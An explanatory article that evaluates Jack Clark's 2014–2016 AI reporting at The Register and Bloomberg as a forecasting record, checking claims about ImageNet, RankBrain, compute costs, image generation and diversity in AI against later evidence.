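# Jack Clark's AI reporting at Bloomberg and The Register, 2014–2016, as a forecasting record

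## What did Jack Clark report, and how can news articles be scored as forecasts?

Jack Clark is a British former technology journalist and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models. From 2014 to 2016 he wrote for The Register, a British technology news site, and then for Bloomberg News. In those years deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, was moving from university laboratories into the products of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Clark's news stories drew on interviews and company figures. They contain a few statements of his own about the future and many more from the people he interviewed, though he seldom gave dates for future events. By December 2026 enough time has passed to check a fair number of these statements.

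### Career

Clark earned a degree in English literature at the University of East Anglia, then worked for the news site ZDNet and as a freelancer. He spent 19 months at The Register in San Francisco covering data systems, cloud networks and computer systems, according to Roush's *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* (2016). In August 2014 he joined Bloomberg to write about Oracle, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Salesforce, which sell computing to businesses. He gradually moved into AI, which was outside his original assignment, and by the summer of 2016 he covered Google, AI and Amazon's cloud-computing arm, according to Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving* (2016). His editor, Alistair Barr, recalled in Entrepreneur in January 2025 that Clark's usual advice on covering the field was to "just read the research papers".

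Roush's *Bloomberg tech reporter Clark leaves SF bureau* (2016) reported his resignation on 5 August 2016. Later that month OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than a year old, introduced him as its strategy and communications director. According to a Chinese profile, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), he had told a colleague that AI mattered more than anything else. The profile also describes an AI conference in Canada in 2015 where Clark interviewed Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, then switched off the recorder and asked how he could work at OpenAI. If that account is right, Clark was already hoping to join the field when he wrote his 2016 articles, and their enthusiasm should be read with that in mind.

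He later became OpenAI's policy director. In December 2020 he and six colleagues left, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He remained interested in forecasting. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that "AI measurement and forecasting" was one of three subjects he wanted to address.

### Neural networks, deep learning and benchmarks

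Most of the AI that Clark covered used neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it arrived through, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The connection strengths come from training rather than being written by hand. During training, the network produces an answer for an example, and a procedure compares that answer with the right one. The procedure then works backwards through the network, changing every connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many examples, the network gives useful answers to cases it wasn't trained on.

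Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Sejnowski (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter*, explained that the learning methods date from the 1980s, but computers of that time could simulate only a few hundred units, with a single layer between input and output. More layers let a network find more abstract features. In a photograph, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to eyes or faces. One change in the 2010s was the greater supply of compute, the amount of calculation available to train and run a system. Dean, in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, credits specialised hardware, along with free software that let many more people use the methods.

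A benchmark is a fixed test used to score AI systems and compare them over time. Benchmarks are the most convenient evidence for checking old claims because statements about them include numbers. Two results in 2012 gave deep learning its reputation. A University of Toronto team used it to win the leading image-recognition competition, and Google trained a large network on unlabelled still images from YouTube. The network learned to recognise cats, and the same approach improved on the previous best accuracy in a standard image test by 70% in relative terms.

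By early 2014, Google had hired Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto professor behind much of the work on deep learning, and had bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general machine intelligence. Facebook had hired Yann LeCun, another leading academic. But the field's achievements were still few. The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014) listed them as reasonable language processing, recognising objects in images and tagging things in videos. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, told the site that the field had not yet found a way of learning from sequences that it was happy with. This was a large gap, because sequences include speech, video and sentences. Serious people considered it an open question whether deep learning or some other approach would close it.

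### The articles

Clark's full archive from these years is much larger than the part of it that anyone can still read freely. Much of what is readable survives because other sites reprinted it. The main texts are these:

- 29 March 2014: the Register feature just quoted, about Jeff Hawkins, inventor of the Palm Pilot, who was building software modelled on the brain's cortex.
- 26 October 2015: Clark (2015), in *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*, described RankBrain, a system that helped Google interpret search queries.
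- 8 December 2015: Clark (2015), in *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the year's progress.
- 18 December 2015: Clark (2015), in *Scientists Ponder How to Create Artificial Intelligence That Won't Destroy Us*, covered a meeting in Montreal on jobs, law and the dangers of very capable machines.
- 3 April 2016: Clark (2016), in *Why AI development is going to get even faster*, a post on his personal site, gave a forecast of his own outside his work for Bloomberg.
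- June 2016: Clark, in *Artificial Intelligence Has a 'Sea of Dudes' Problem*, wrote about the shortage of women in AI and about narrow training data.
- 19 July 2016: Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016) is a reprint of his Bloomberg story on saving power in data centres.
- 21 July 2016: Clark (2016), in *Google Sprints Ahead in AI Building Blocks, Leaving Rivals Wary*, reported on TensorFlow, Google's free software for building neural networks. The Macau Daily Times (2016) reprinted it four days later.

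It is hard to say how many of his stories are missing from the list above. NDTV's *Jack Clark Bloomberg*, an index on an Indian news site, has seven from between December 2015 and July 2016, two of which are on the list. The others include one about American football clips in search results and one about a Taliban smartphone app. When OpenAI hired him, it singled out his articles on memory networks, image generation, reinforcement learning for robots (training by trial and error, with a reward for good results) and diversity in AI. Of these subjects, only diversity is represented above. Reprints also favour stories with a famous company in the headline, so the surviving set probably leans towards Google and away from the research reporting that OpenAI admired. This could make his record look better or worse than it was, since research stories give a reporter more chances both to spot something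 early and to be wrong.

### From statement to verdict

Scoring an article starts with identifying who made each prediction. Clark's own predictions are statements about the future that he makes in his own voice, such as his claim in the TensorFlow article that Google "will soon begin generating revenue from this lead". A reported prediction belongs to a source. In the article of 18 December 2015, Ng warned that huge numbers of people in mid-career would need retraining. The accuracy of that warning counts for or against Ng, and Clark is responsible only for judging it worth printing. An implied forecast is a present trend that an article presents as important in a way that suggests it will continue. For example, Clark wrote in October 2015 that companies "are starting to entrust their most valuable businesses" to systems partly under the control of machine intelligence. The sentence describes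 2015, but reporting the trend would make little sense if Clark expected it to end in 2016.

Plain reports of fact fall outside all three groups. For example, RankBrain's reported success rate in a Google test is not a forecast, whether or not it is correct. The text of an article is safer evidence of what Clark meant than its headline, because editors usually write headlines. *RankBrain and Google Search* (2015), a blog post from the week of the RankBrain story, gives Bloomberg's headline as "Google Turning Its Lucrative Web Search Over to AI Machines", but the reprint had a different one.

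Next, before looking up what happened, the scorer uses the article's wording to decide what to measure, what level counts as success and what the deadline is. "Soon" in a business story can reasonably mean within two years. If an article gives no timeframe, the scorer judges the forecast by how things stand in December 2026, which is generous to the forecaster.

Each claim then gets one of four verdicts. A claim held up if events met the criterion by the deadline. It held up in part if the direction was right but the size, timing or company was wrong, or if only one part of a two-part claim came true. It did not hold up if the deadline passed and events fell short or went the other way. It cannot be scored if two fair-minded readers would not agree on a criterion, or if the evidence needed to apply it does not exist.

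An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a story published on 3 March 2015 has the headline "Parcel Firms Put Neural Networks in Charge of Sorting". The reporter writes that carriers are starting to trust the technology with their main hubs. An executive says that within five years no human hand will touch a package. In the last paragraph, the reporter writes that the change could transform the industry.

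The reporter's sentence is an implied forecast, and a fair criterion is that most of the five largest carriers sort this way at their main hubs by December 2026. If four of the five do, the forecast held up. The executive's statement is a reported prediction with a deadline of March 2020. It did not hold up, because people were still loading the vans that month, and the miss is recorded as the executive's. "Could transform the industry" is compatible with nearly any outcome, so it cannot be scored. An overall score for the article would hide these three different results.

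### Why there is no accuracy score

Researchers who study forecasting normally use a formula, and the most common is the Brier score. For one forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster stated and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

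The error is squared so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse.

Clark's articles state no probabilities and almost no dates, so a scorer would have to invent the p in the formula. If "will soon" is taken to mean 95%, the penalty for a miss is 0.90, but if it is taken to mean 70%, the penalty is 0.49. The score would mostly measure how the scorer interprets Clark's wording. A simple percentage of claims that came true is little better, because it depends on how the scorer divides sentences into claims and counts easy predictions the same as hard ones. For example, Clark's prediction about revenue from TensorFlow came directly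 before a sentence on Google's plan to sell the service, so getting it right depended more on a good source than on foresight.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong met the same difficulty in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), when he examined the forecasts for 2009 in a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Armstrong split the text into separate claims and asked volunteers to grade each one on a five-step scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. The volunteers found fewer than half of the claims true or weakly true, while Kurzweil had put his own accuracy at 86%. Loose wording allows grades to differ this much, and even a careful scorer working alone lacks the check that several independent readers provide.

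### Hindsight and the choice of reporter

Vague sentences seem more prescient over time when the trend behind them continues. A reader in 2026 will almost inevitably read Clark's remark about companies entrusting their businesses to machine intelligence as a prediction, but a Bloomberg subscriber in 2015 probably took it as a comment on Google's search engine. Setting the scoring criterion before judging the articles helps only partly, because whoever sets it already knows what happened over the following decade.

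A better corrective is to look at what informed people doubted at the time, and to give more credit to claims they would have disputed than to claims everyone in the field already accepted. Hawkins told The Register in 2014 that deep learning might be another blind path. Around the start of 2016, a contributor to Edge's *What Do You Consider the Most Interesting Recent News?* (2016) welcomed signs of a more sober mood and argued that deep learning alone would not solve many of the problems involved in general AI, such as spatial and deductive reasoning.

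Choosing Clark introduces selection bias. People look up his old articles because he later helped found one of the leading AI companies, which he could do only because deep learning succeeded. If it had stalled in 2017, the same articles would be forgotten. A good record could also be luck. If a hundred technology reporters each have a one-in-eight chance of picking three rising trends in a row, about twelve or thirteen of them will do it by chance, and the reporter whose archive gets read may well be one of them.

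The remedy would be to score his contemporaries in the same way, which nobody appears to have done, but even a quick look shows that others were also covering deep learning. Four days before Clark's review of 2015, *Why Memory and Mimicry Are The Next Big Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* (Higginbotham, 2015) described to Fortune readers what might follow the technique's first successes. Later that month, *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015* (Mallah, 2015) reviewed the year and reported that people in the field saw progress accelerating. Fortune's *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (2016) explained the technique to a general business audience. Clark was early by the standards of the general press, but noticing deep learning at the end of 2015 earns him little credit on its own. His credit has to depend on which parts of it he picked out and how far he thought they would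 go.

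## What did "Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence" claim, and what came of it?

Bloomberg published Clark's review of 2015 on 8 December, the week AI researchers met in Montreal for the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Clark gave reasons for the year's progress and examples from large companies and start-ups. His tone was restrained for the time. A day later, 21st Century Tech's *Top Human Minds Meet in Montreal to Discuss Artificial Minds* (2015) agreed with him that AI was advancing faster each year. It also said that IBM's Watson was proving better than doctors at diagnosis and that AI programs were exhibiting self-awareness, but Clark made no such claims. Bloomberg ran six charts with the article, but the free reprint omits them, and only some of their figures survive elsewhere.

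### Image recognition

Clark's most measurable claim was that computers could now recognise what is in a photograph as well as a person can. The claim came from the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. The organisers gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million training photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories such as "cowboy boot", and scored each system on 100,000 other photographs whose labels they kept secret. Many photographs show several objects but have only one official label, so a system could name five categories for each. A system's top-5 error is the percentage of photographs for which none of those five was the official label.

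Clark's chart probably used the same figures as *Large-Scale Deep Learning for Intelligent Computer Systems*, a slide deck by Jeff Dean, the Google engineer Clark quoted on the pace of progress. The deck lists error rates of 16.4% for 2012, 11.7% for 2013, 6.66% for 2014 and 3.46% for 2015, against 5.1% for Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who took the test.

The figure for 2015 did not come from the contest. ImageNet (2015) announced that year's results on 10 December, two days after Clark's article. The 3.46% comes from Google's *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which combined four networks and scored them on a practice set with public labels. On the secret test set the same combination scored 3.58%. Microsoft won the contest with 3.57%, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, reported. The gap is too small to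 matter for Clark's point, but the official series looks like this:

| Year | Contest winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | about 3.0% |
| 2017 | Momenta and University of Oxford | 2.25% |

On the figures available to Clark, the error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 3.46% in 2015, or by about 40% a year. Two more years at that rate would have brought it to about 1.2% in 2017, but the winner's error that year was almost twice that. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) report in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* that the error fell by only about a sixth in 2016 and a little under a quarter in 2017. Clark did not make this extrapolation himself, so the miss does not count against him, but it shows how risky it would have been to read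 his chart as a forecast of how fast the error would fall.

Very low error scores are suspect partly because some of the labels are wrong. The contest's organisers estimated that 0.3% were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000-image practice set and put the figure at about 12%. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category. One photograph of a suspension bridge was officially labelled "pier". A system that scores well against such labels has partly learned the labellers' habits. The organisers retired the classification track after 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

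The comparison with a human was also narrow, because the human error rate in the chart came from one trained volunteer. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that this person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with the list of categories and 13 example pictures of each on the screen. The volunteer got 5.1% wrong, while Google's 2014 system got 6.8% wrong on the same images. A second volunteer, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong.

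People and machines also failed on different pictures. About 37% of the first volunteer's errors involved fine distinctions, such as those among the 120 or so breeds of dog in the contest, and another 24% came from not realising that a category existed. Google's system was good at dog breeds but missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, which the volunteer never missed. Microsoft had already passed the human score in February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%. The paper warned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, because Microsoft's system still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects.

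Much of that unevenness remains. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), frontier models approached or exceeded human performance at reading text in images. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on visual questions that people find easy, and the best result was 65.6%, even with three attempts per question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on fine distinctions and 31.7% on grounding (finding the part of a picture that a question refers to). *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as scanning it or following a path through it. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested in July 2026, solved 10.6% of them, while three people averaged 96.1%.

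Clark implied that machines would keep getting better at naming objects, and they did. By 2017 the winning system's error rate was less than half the human rate. The broader reading, that computers could now see as well as people, was partly right.

### Causes and costs

Clark attributed the progress to cheaper and more powerful cloud computing, more data, and free or inexpensive software tools. Together, he wrote, these had made neural networks "relatively cheap". All three causes were real. Nvidia and IBM offered teams in the 2015 ImageNet contest up to 30 days of free cloud computing, and Google had released TensorFlow a month before the article. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* pointed out that several famous breakthroughs had used old methods on new collections of data. For example, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used a fourteen-year-old planning algorithm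 and a six-year-old collection of grandmaster games.

Clark's list left out better methods, and a good example appeared the same week. In February, Microsoft's researchers had found that adding layers could make a network worse. Their 30-layer network had a top-5 error of 16.6%, against 13.3% for one with 14 layers. By December they had fixed this by having each block of layers learn only a correction to its input, which the network added to the input before passing it on. This let them train a network of 152 layers and win the contest. Google's researchers also improved efficiency. Their December system made about a quarter fewer errors than Microsoft's February system, with about a sixth of the calculation.

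The phrase "relatively cheap" was fair in 2015. Microsoft trained the networks behind its February result in three to four weeks each, on four or eight graphics processors, which a university department could afford. But Dean said in his slides that neural networks get better with more data, bigger models and more computation. If that is true, a company that wants the best system has to keep spending more.

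That is what happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Those commitments also cover the computing needed to serve customers, so they overstate the cost of training.

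Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a system that cost $100 million to train would cost about $460,000 to match three years later, even if the price of computing stayed the same. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic similarly wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in December 2026, that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

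Clark's claim about low costs held up in part. Reproducing recent results is cheap, but improving on them costs more than almost anyone in 2015 would have guessed. The three causes he named continued to matter, but he left out what may have been the largest one.

### What the companies were doing

Clark reported that deep learning had gone from sporadic use at Google in 2012 to more than 2,700 projects. Jeff Dean's slides show the same growth as a count of code directories containing model files, which is a loose measure because a directory may hold a major product or an abandoned experiment. According to High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, the research team worked directly with a few product groups, beginning with speech recognition, where its first model cut word errors by 30%. Other groups heard about this work and asked for help. A fair test of the implied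 forecast is whether most of Google's main consumer products rely on deep learning by December 2026. They do, so the forecast was correct, although it was easy to make by late 2015.

Clark also wrote that the laboratories of Google, Facebook and Microsoft published a large share of their research. This was plainly true at the time. Google's December paper gave the layout of its network, the number of processors and the training settings, in enough detail for a well-equipped rival to rebuild it. But there was already a small sign of change in the 2015 ImageNet contest, which let teams submit "closed" entries with little more than an abstract because some industrial teams could not reveal their methods.

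OpenAI went much further in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Company laboratories still publish a great deal, especially on safety and on how models work internally, but they rarely explain how to build their best systems. The implied forecast held up in part, but it was wrong about the research with the most commercial value.

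Clark's shorter examples had mixed results:

- IBM had named AI as one of its greatest opportunities for growth. This was IBM's own prediction, and it held up in part. The market grew enormously, but other companies took most of it. IBM agreed in 2022 to sell the main assets of its Watson health business, then returned with new AI products for companies in 2023.
- Microsoft had shown a version of Skype that translated speech. The implied forecast that spoken translation would become an ordinary product held up. Google and Apple both added it to calls or earphones in 2025, the year Microsoft closed Skype.
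- Facebook researchers had built software that described pictures to blind people. This held up too. Facebook released such a feature in 2016, and from 2023 the app Be My Eyes used GPT-4 to answer blind users' questions about their photographs.
- CrowdFlower, which paid online workers to label data, was Clark's evidence of a growing demand for training data. The demand held up better than the company, which changed its name and was part of the Australian firm Appen by 2019. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, another supplier of training data.

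Labelling has changed since CrowdFlower's day. Volkov and colleagues got the best labels from people and models working together. They trained seven annotators themselves because casual online workers struggle with fine distinctions. When GPT-4o disagreed with these annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time.

### From Atari to science

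In 2015, DeepMind made the cover of the journal *Nature* with a program that learned to play Atari video games. The program received the pixels on the screen and the score, and used reinforcement learning to estimate how many points each possible move would eventually bring. It usually chose the move with the highest estimate. Clark's article included the suggestion that such software could lead to uses in medicine and science.

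The obstacle was the huge number of attempts a learner of this type needs. Dean told Fortune in 2016 that a robot can take only so many actions in a day, while a simulation run on many computers can supply a million examples. The reward is also less clear outside games, because a task like making a cup of coffee involves many steps and has no score.

Some scientific problems can be approached as games. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster ways of multiplying certain grids of numbers by treating the search as a single-player game. AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known scientific success, instead learned to predict the shapes of proteins mainly from shapes that laboratories had already measured. It brought two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Medicine has also relied more on image recognition than on game-playing. Fortune anticipated this in 2016, when it described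 start-ups that hoped to read X-rays and scans. Most of the AI medical devices that US regulators have cleared are for radiology.

Reinforcement learning became central again through language models. A system that starts from nothing will almost never stumble on a correct mathematical proof, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. A language model trained on a vast amount of text can produce plausible attempts, and it improves when a checker rewards the ones that succeed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason this way, but that does not prove the training caused it.

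The suggestion was partly right. Scientists did start using reinforcement learning, but language models provided much of the knowledge that made it useful to them, and medicine mostly used other methods.

### The face generator

Clark also mentioned that Indico, a Boston start-up, had worked with Facebook to teach a computer to paint faces. He was almost certainly referring to *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, a November 2015 paper by Alec Radford and Luke Metz of Indico and Soumith Chintala of Facebook. The companies, subject and date all match.

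The method trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator, in turn, learns to make pictures that the second network misclassifies as real. Radford, Metz and Chintala found a design that made this unstable process much more reliable. They also found that arithmetic on the generator's input numbers changed the pictures in meaningful ways. When they took the numbers for a smiling woman, subtracted those for a woman with a neutral expression and added those for a neutral man, the generator produced a smiling man. Dean's slides describe the same effect with words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

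The pictures were tiny, only 64 pixels on each side, but within about three years related systems produced faces that people could easily mistake for photographs. Around 2022, most image generation switched to a different technique, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. The implied forecast that computers would learn to create convincing pictures came true. It also deserves more credit than the claim about Google, since few business readers in 2015 would have expected it.

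Radford's later career makes the choice look even better, although Clark could not have known that. The 2015 paper's larger aim was to learn useful features from unlabelled data and reuse them for other tasks. After joining OpenAI, Radford applied the same idea to text as lead author of the 2018 paper that introduced GPT. He then led the work on CLIP, a 2021 system that matches pictures with captions and helped the image generators of 2022 follow written instructions. Clark had noticed Radford, who became a central figure in language models, but his article did not cover language models.

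### Two other views of the year

Richard Mallah's list of breakthroughs, published three weeks later by the Future of Life Institute, overlaps with Clark's article but is much closer to the research. Like Clark, Mallah described systems that play Atari games and image generators that compete with a critic. He also included a single network that could play several games, robots in Berkeley that learned to screw caps on bottles, and a University of Toronto system that drew pictures from short written descriptions. The Toronto system was closer than Clark's face generator to the tools that millions of people were using by 2023. Clark was stronger on cost, data and the interests of large companies, which Mallah hardly discussed.

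Mallah also took more risk than Clark by making predictions for 2016, which are easier to check than anything in Clark's article. He wrote that an AI would finally dominate the game of Go, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol that March. He also expected "some impressive dialogue systems", but the public had to wait for those until ChatGPT in late 2022.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was the Edge contributor who had welcomed a more sober mood. Brooks (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence*, accepted most of the facts that Clark reported and called the performance of deep learning "stunning", but he objected to the conclusions people drew from it. If a person can translate a story about a child's death, we can assume they also know which characters will grieve. A translation program of 2015 had no such understanding, so its skill at translation was poor evidence of skill at any other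 task. The same objection applies to the ImageNet comparison, where a machine that could name a rare breed of dog might fail to recognize a quill. It applies less to later language models, which can translate the story and discuss the grief.

One of Brooks's doubts about deep learning concerned spatial reasoning, where results are now split. GPT-6 Astra reached human performance on two-dimensional spatial tasks in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, while models of the same year failed most of the tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. Brooks was right to be cautious about self-driving cars, which took years longer to reach ordinary streets than their makers had promised. But he also expected progress in AI to be "slow and steady, and not explosive", and saw no scientific reason to expect a sustained run of breakthroughs. Clark's article was vague about the future, but it was the better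 guide on that question.

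## Which signals in his other articles held up?

Clark's narrower stories are easier to test than his review of 2015 because each covers one system or problem and can be checked against years of later evidence.

### RankBrain and AI in Google search

In October 2015 Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist at Google, told Clark that an AI system nicknamed RankBrain had spent the past few months interpreting a "very large fraction" of Google search queries. About five engineers had started the project, and Amit Singhal, then head of search, approved it for all of Google search in early 2015. RankBrain was particularly good with the 15% of each day's queries that were new to Google.

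New queries are hard for a search engine because it relies heavily on records of past searches. Navboost, one of Google's older systems, ranks results partly by which ones people clicked after a given query, so it has no clicks to use when nobody has typed the query before. RankBrain instead converted words and phrases into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to phrases that people use in similar ways, so the system can guess what an unfamiliar phrase means from the familiar phrases with the nearest vectors.

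A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Clark's example of an ambiguous query was "What's the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain?" A system that matched individual words might return pages about shoppers. In an illustration with invented numbers, the query has the vector (4, 3), "apex predator" has (3, 4) and "consumer rights" has (−3, 4). All three have length 5. The cosine with the query is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for "apex predator" and (−12 + 12)/25 = 0 for "consumer rights", so the search engine should favor pages about predators. Real systems use far more numbers for each phrase.

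Corrado said that RankBrain had become the third-most-important signal in Google's ranking within months. Clark also reported a test in which Google's search engineers looked at some pages and guessed which ones Google would rank first. The engineers were right 70% of the time and RankBrain 80%. But the test measured agreement with Google's ranking, so it could not show that RankBrain improved the results. If Google ranked a poor page first, an engineer who picked a better page was marked wrong, while RankBrain could be marked right for picking the poor one.

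A user called iamlost pointed this out about a week later in *Google Search Powered by Artificial Intelligence, RankBrain*, a webmasters' forum thread started by engine (2015). Others missed it, including The Christian Science Monitor, which reported in *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* that Google had found RankBrain better at ranking web pages. Clark had encouraged that reading by introducing the test with the words "living up to its AI hype", which he applied to RankBrain.

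Corrado gave him better evidence. Google had tried turning RankBrain off, and Corrado said the harm to users was like that of forgetting to serve half the pages on Wikipedia. Google later estimated that losing Wikipedia completely would lower its main quality score, which comes from human raters, by about half a point. In 2020 Google deliberately lowered quality by a full point for about three months, and the associated fall in its worldwide search revenue was less than 1%. If Corrado had a similar measure in mind, RankBrain was a solid improvement that most users would not have noticed.

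Bloomberg's headline about Google "turning" search over to AI machines went well beyond Clark's text, in which he called RankBrain one of "hundreds" of signals. Gary Illyes, an analyst at Google, also described it on Twitter that day as "just one of the many signals", according to ASCII.jp.

The US government's antitrust case against Google later showed that the headline was far from true. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records that engineers had hand-crafted almost every signal apart from RankBrain and a later system called DeepRank. They studied the data, chose a curve to turn each measurement into a score, and set the thresholds. According to Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*, Kim's reason was that Google knows what to fix when a hand-crafted signal breaks. Another exhibit from the U.S. Department of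 Justice describes a growing reliance on machine learning, but Google got better results by combining learned and traditional signals than by using either alone. Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive, testified in 2023 that Google had not turned its ranking over to these systems.

Clark's own sentence about companies entrusting their businesses to machine intelligence was more careful, because it included the words "in part". An early sign that he was right came in February 2016, when John Giannandrea, Google's head of machine learning, replaced Singhal as head of search (Fortune, 2016).

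The larger change came from language models. In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, model-written summaries that usually appear above the links. They appeared on about 6% of queries in January 2025 and nearly 20% that May, according to figures from the marketing firm Semrush in *Answer Engines Redefine Search* (Communications of the ACM). Google then added AI Mode, which *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a conversational service that splits a question into many searches and writes one answer with links. In May 2026 Google put its Gemini 3.5 Flash model behind the main search box and called this the biggest change to the box in more than 25 years. *Google Shifts to AI Search* (Schneid, 2026) reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by then, and that Google's quarterly advertising revenue had risen almost 16% in a year, to $77 billion.

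Google's conversational version of search, AI Mode, accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the traffic firm Similarweb that Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*. But that figure is becoming harder to interpret because Google is merging AI Mode, AI Overviews and ordinary search into one product, as Haynes (2026) explained in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*.

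Clark's implied forecast held up. The headline, which an editor wrote, partly held up, but mainly because of a technology that hardly existed at the time. Neither the headline nor the article anticipated the harm to websites. RankBrain helped people find websites, while AI Overviews often make visiting them unnecessary. The Pew Research Center found that only 1% of Google users who saw an AI summary clicked a link in it.

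### "Sea of Dudes"

In June 2016 Clark wrote about the people who build AI systems. Women were 13.7% of attendees at the 2015 NIPS conference, held in Montreal the week of his review of the year. GenderAvenger's *#GoodRead* reproduces a passage in which the philanthropist Melinda Gates also noted that women's share of computer science graduates had fallen from a peak of 37% to 17%. The article's title came from Margaret Mitchell, a Microsoft researcher, who estimated that she had worked with about ten women and hundreds of men in five years.

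Clark argued in his own voice that narrow data and narrow teams would affect the technology. He wrote that speech recognition software trained only on people speaking proper British English would struggle with the slang and diction of someone from an American inner city. If only men taught computers to act like humans, he said, the machines' view of the world would be "narrow by default".

Later research strongly supports the first cause. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so it came from how the systems handled pronunciation rather than from slang. This finding is very close to Clark's example.

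Research on face analysis had a similar result. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Within about a year, the tested companies sharply reduced the error rate for darker-skinned women. A company can't change its workforce much in that time, which suggests that the errors came more directly from data and testing than from the makeup of the workforce.

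The effect of a team's makeup is harder to isolate. In 2019 New York University's AI Now Institute linked the industry's lack of diversity to products that repeat patterns of racial and gender bias. Women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, according to institute figures cited by Security Magazine. But nearly every large company had both a mostly male staff and narrow data, so comparing companies cannot show which one caused the bias.

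In an experiment reported in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores, and randomly gave each engineer either biased or better training data. The data accounted for most of the bias, and women's programs were no less biased than men's. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups made them more accurate. This gives some support for mixed teams, though for a different reason from the one Clark gave.

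Mitchell argued that gender affects "the types of questions that we ask", and the evidence for this version of the argument is better. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that women were more likely than men to consider social, ethical and political matters in their AI papers. Joy Buolamwini began studying face-analysis software after a program failed to detect her dark-skinned face.

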